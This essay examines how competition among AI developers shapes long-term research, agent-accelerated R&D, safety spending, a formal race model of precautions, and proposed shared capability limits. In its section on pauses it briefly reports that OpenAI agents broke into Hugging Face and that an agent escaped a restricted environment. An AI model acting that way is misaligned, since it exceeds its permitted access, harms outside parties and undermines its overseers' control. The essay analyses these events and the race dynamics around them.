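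### Signs of patience

Google has kept several long programmes going through the AI race. Its self-driving car project, now Waymo, began in 2009 and opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo had started taking outside investment that year, so search profits funded most of the development before the launch but not all of the growth after it. Google presented its Willow quantum chip in December 2024, about a decade after it began building quantum hardware. DeepMind, whose earlier work on proteins took years to succeed, released models for controlling robots in March 2025 and AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, that June.

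These examples support the claim that an old, profitable business can fund long-term research. But Google started the longest programmes before ChatGPT appeared, and continuing an old programme takes less conviction than starting a new one. The list would also omit any projects that Google quietly dropped.

Companies without an older business also do some work with no obvious product. OpenAI, for example, has published results on long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. This work may have shorter-term aims than it appears to, because a famous proof is good publicity and mathematics is a convenient test for the next model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research, which is a long time for this industry but short compared with Waymo's development.

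Safe Superintelligence is a more direct test of whether a company needs a moat to fund long research. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two partners in June 2024 and promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It had no revenue, yet by the spring of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. LeCun's new company, which also plans years of research, reportedly raised about $1 billion in 2026.

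Sutskever has argued that the gap between his company, Safe Superintelligence, and its richer competitors is smaller than it looks, because they use so much of their computing for customers and product features. OpenAI's figures for 2024 suggest that this narrows the gap only a little. Excluding inference and final training runs, OpenAI's computing spending that year was about $4.5 billion, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised for all its work.

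Investors have therefore been willing to fund long research at companies without a moat, at least when the founders are as famous as these, but they have not yet done so for ten years. They could also hope to sell early. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, and when that failed it hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

### When money can replace researchers' time

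Companies have always had to find researchers to turn money into research, and few people can do the work. AI agents, which carry out tasks largely on their own, could let a developer use computing in place of some of the researchers' time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June, agents in the company's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday by a person. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

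At $600 a day, the median researcher would use $150,000 of AI over 250 working days, although the computing presumably costs OpenAI less than its customers pay. OpenAI also found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks at several levels of difficulty. The agents still needed considerable human guidance, especially on more complex tasks.

Partial automation can speed up a project only to a limited extent. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of a researcher's work and agents can do a fraction *a* of that work instantly. The researcher still has to work 100(1 − *a*) hours, so the project can go at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast.

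| Share of the work agents can do | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 100% | No limit from researchers' time |

At 75 per cent, a developer with unlimited cash can work at most four times as fast as before unless it hires more researchers. Money becomes a close substitute for researchers only as the share approaches 100 per cent. Computing power would then be the main limit, and OpenAI already expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

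If that happened, the old argument about rich firms would be stronger. Cash would buy research more reliably, and a departing scientist would take less of it away. A developer could also use its best model for its own research before selling it, which would turn a lead in models into a lead in research. But a rich latecomer could buy its way into the field without persuading hundreds of people to change jobs.

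The benefit of automation for long research is less clear. In OpenAI's data, high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced, and over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Agents do best on work with a clear result, and such work is easier to find in preparing the next model than in a ten-year programme. Researchers might spend the time they save on harder questions, or on running more experiments for the next release. OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached a record in August, partly because the company had more computing power.

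*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of AI research work at Anthropic in August 2026 and did none of it fully autonomously. An outside evaluation found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Readers cannot check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster.

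### Who gains from safety research

Safety research is an extreme case of low appropriability, meaning that the developer captures little of its value, because preventing accidents also benefits people who never buy the developer's model. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and prevents harm that would cost society $50 million on average. If the developer would bear only a tenth of that harm, through lost customers and damages, the precaution is worth $5 million to it, so it will not pay for the precaution. Published safety methods also help competitors that paid nothing for them.

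Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is the first detailed account by a leading developer of how much computing it uses for safety. Safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). The figure covers one week at one company and relies on Anthropic's own definition of safety work. Some safety research also needs much more thought than computing. But Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so it would be surprising if its competitors' shares were much higher.

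In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. The team broke up in May 2024 after its leaders resigned, and Fortune reported that the team never received that much. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have become a smaller share of the company's computing as the total grew. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 per cent of the 2026 amount.

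### A model of a race with a shared danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models how competition might affect precautions. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI, and only the first to finish matters. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone, including the winner.

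A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, that each knows how capable the other is, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and losing is worth s(1 − e). It has no reason to cut its precautions as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can safely choose

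s = Δ/e

or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent risk of disaster. A lead of 0.5 would let it remove the risk entirely. A large lead permits caution because the second team would have to take such a gamble to overtake that it prefers to lose.

The effect of extra teams and extra information depends on how much capability varies. Each of n teams has a capability equally likely to take any value from 0 to μ. If no team knows its own capability or the others', each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne). If each knows only its own capability, c, it chooses c/[e(n − 1) + 1]. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

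| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger here because the leader's average lead shrinks and each team is less likely to win without cutting corners. Information about teams' positions also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is behind or only just ahead takes larger risks than one that doesn't know its position and might be far ahead.

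Neither result holds for all values. If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams run a risk of 56 per cent when each knows only its own capability, but 42 per cent when all capabilities are public. With very low enmity, an extra team can slightly reduce the risk, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level, so Δ is small and the model predicts few precautions. But it leaves out several things that should make developers more careful. The model's race ends with one winner, whereas a real developer that loses a month can try again with its next AI system. Real developers also answer to customers, courts and regulators, and some precautions make an AI system more useful instead of slowing its developer down. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on how dangerous a shortcut is, but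 in practice the developer least worried about an accident may be the quickest to take the risk.

### Promises that depend on the competition

Developers' safety policies have changed in the direction the model suggests. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to TIME, the new policy promises a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

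OpenAI had made a smaller change in April 2025. Its revised policy allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, but the company does not plan to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that outside evaluators are the only part of the plan Anthropic will adopt by itself. He also reads it as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve AI. In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety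 rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

OpenAI has nevertheless paused some work without waiting for its competitors. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted environment.

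Short pauses cost a developer much less than long ones. Under the formula of Zhang and colleagues, a developer with 27 per cent of the market would lose about 8 per cent of its sales if it fell two weeks further behind, and about 64 per cent if it fell six months further behind. A developer can therefore survive a short pause to repair a known fault, but an open-ended pause could ruin it unless its competitors also stop.

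Pausing the training of one model does not stop research. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing it gave to models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent in a week, while computing for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that total computing for this kind of training fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI suggests that debates about pacing should cover where the freed computing goes. In this case, much of it seems to have gone to training and experiments on other models rather than to long research or safety.

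### The proposals for agreed limits

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had called stopping the creation of superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult".

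The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one eighth every time has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit would bar developers from going below a set perplexity unless they showed adequate safeguards.

Kaplan responded for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own record on an equivalent measure, offered to work on shared standards, and warned of three problems. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, it is easy to game, and a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure perplexity before that stage, when a model has only learned to predict text, so a developer could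 stop just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model far more capable without breaking the rule.

In the race model, a team can also gain by secretly breaking a safety agreement. If the two teams in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, agree on full safety, the second team gets 0.5 by keeping the agreement and almost 0.7 by secretly cutting its precautions just enough to win. It will cheat unless it expects a penalty worth at least 0.2. Constantin notes that OpenAI's post doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

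Checking would also require developers to reveal how capable their models are, and in the race model, knowing this can lead competitors to take more risks. Kaplan's disclosure could therefore help developers reach an agreement or, if none follows, intensify the race.

A limit would hurt the leading developers most. Once they reached it they would have to wait, while open-weight developers a few months behind could catch up and offer similar models for less. A limit that covered only American companies would remove their lead over Chinese ones. Customers would lose too, because an agreement among competitors to hold back better products has the same commercial effect as a cartel, whatever its purpose. Such an agreement might need protection from antitrust law.

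### Whether competition makes models safer

Competition also gives developers a reason to make models reliable. Businesses that let an agent change their software or answer their customers want one that follows instructions and does not invent facts, and they can switch if another model does better. Anthropic has presented safety as a commercial advantage for years (Particle.news' *Anthropic Reasserts Efficiency-and-Safety Playbook in AI Race as It Scales Compute*), and judging by its revenue, this has at least not driven customers away.

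However, customers notice some failures much more easily than others. They soon discover if an agent deletes files, but they cannot easily tell whether it would help someone make a weapon or behave differently once it was much more capable. Most of the harm from those less visible failures would also fall on other people. Competition therefore rewards work on everyday reliability more than work on preventing rare disasters, although some methods help with both.

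A company with a secure lead would have more room to be careful, but it might not be. Google kept its chatbots from the public while nothing threatened its search business, then released one within four months of ChatGPT. That fits the idea that a large lead allows caution, though Google also had advertising and a reputation to protect. AT&T was about as secure as a company can be, and it suppressed the answering machine. A leader with spare money could as easily spend it on extending its lead, on other businesses or on its shareholders as on safety. If Anthropic divided an extra $1 billion of research computing in the same proportions as in that week of July, about $60 million would go to safety.
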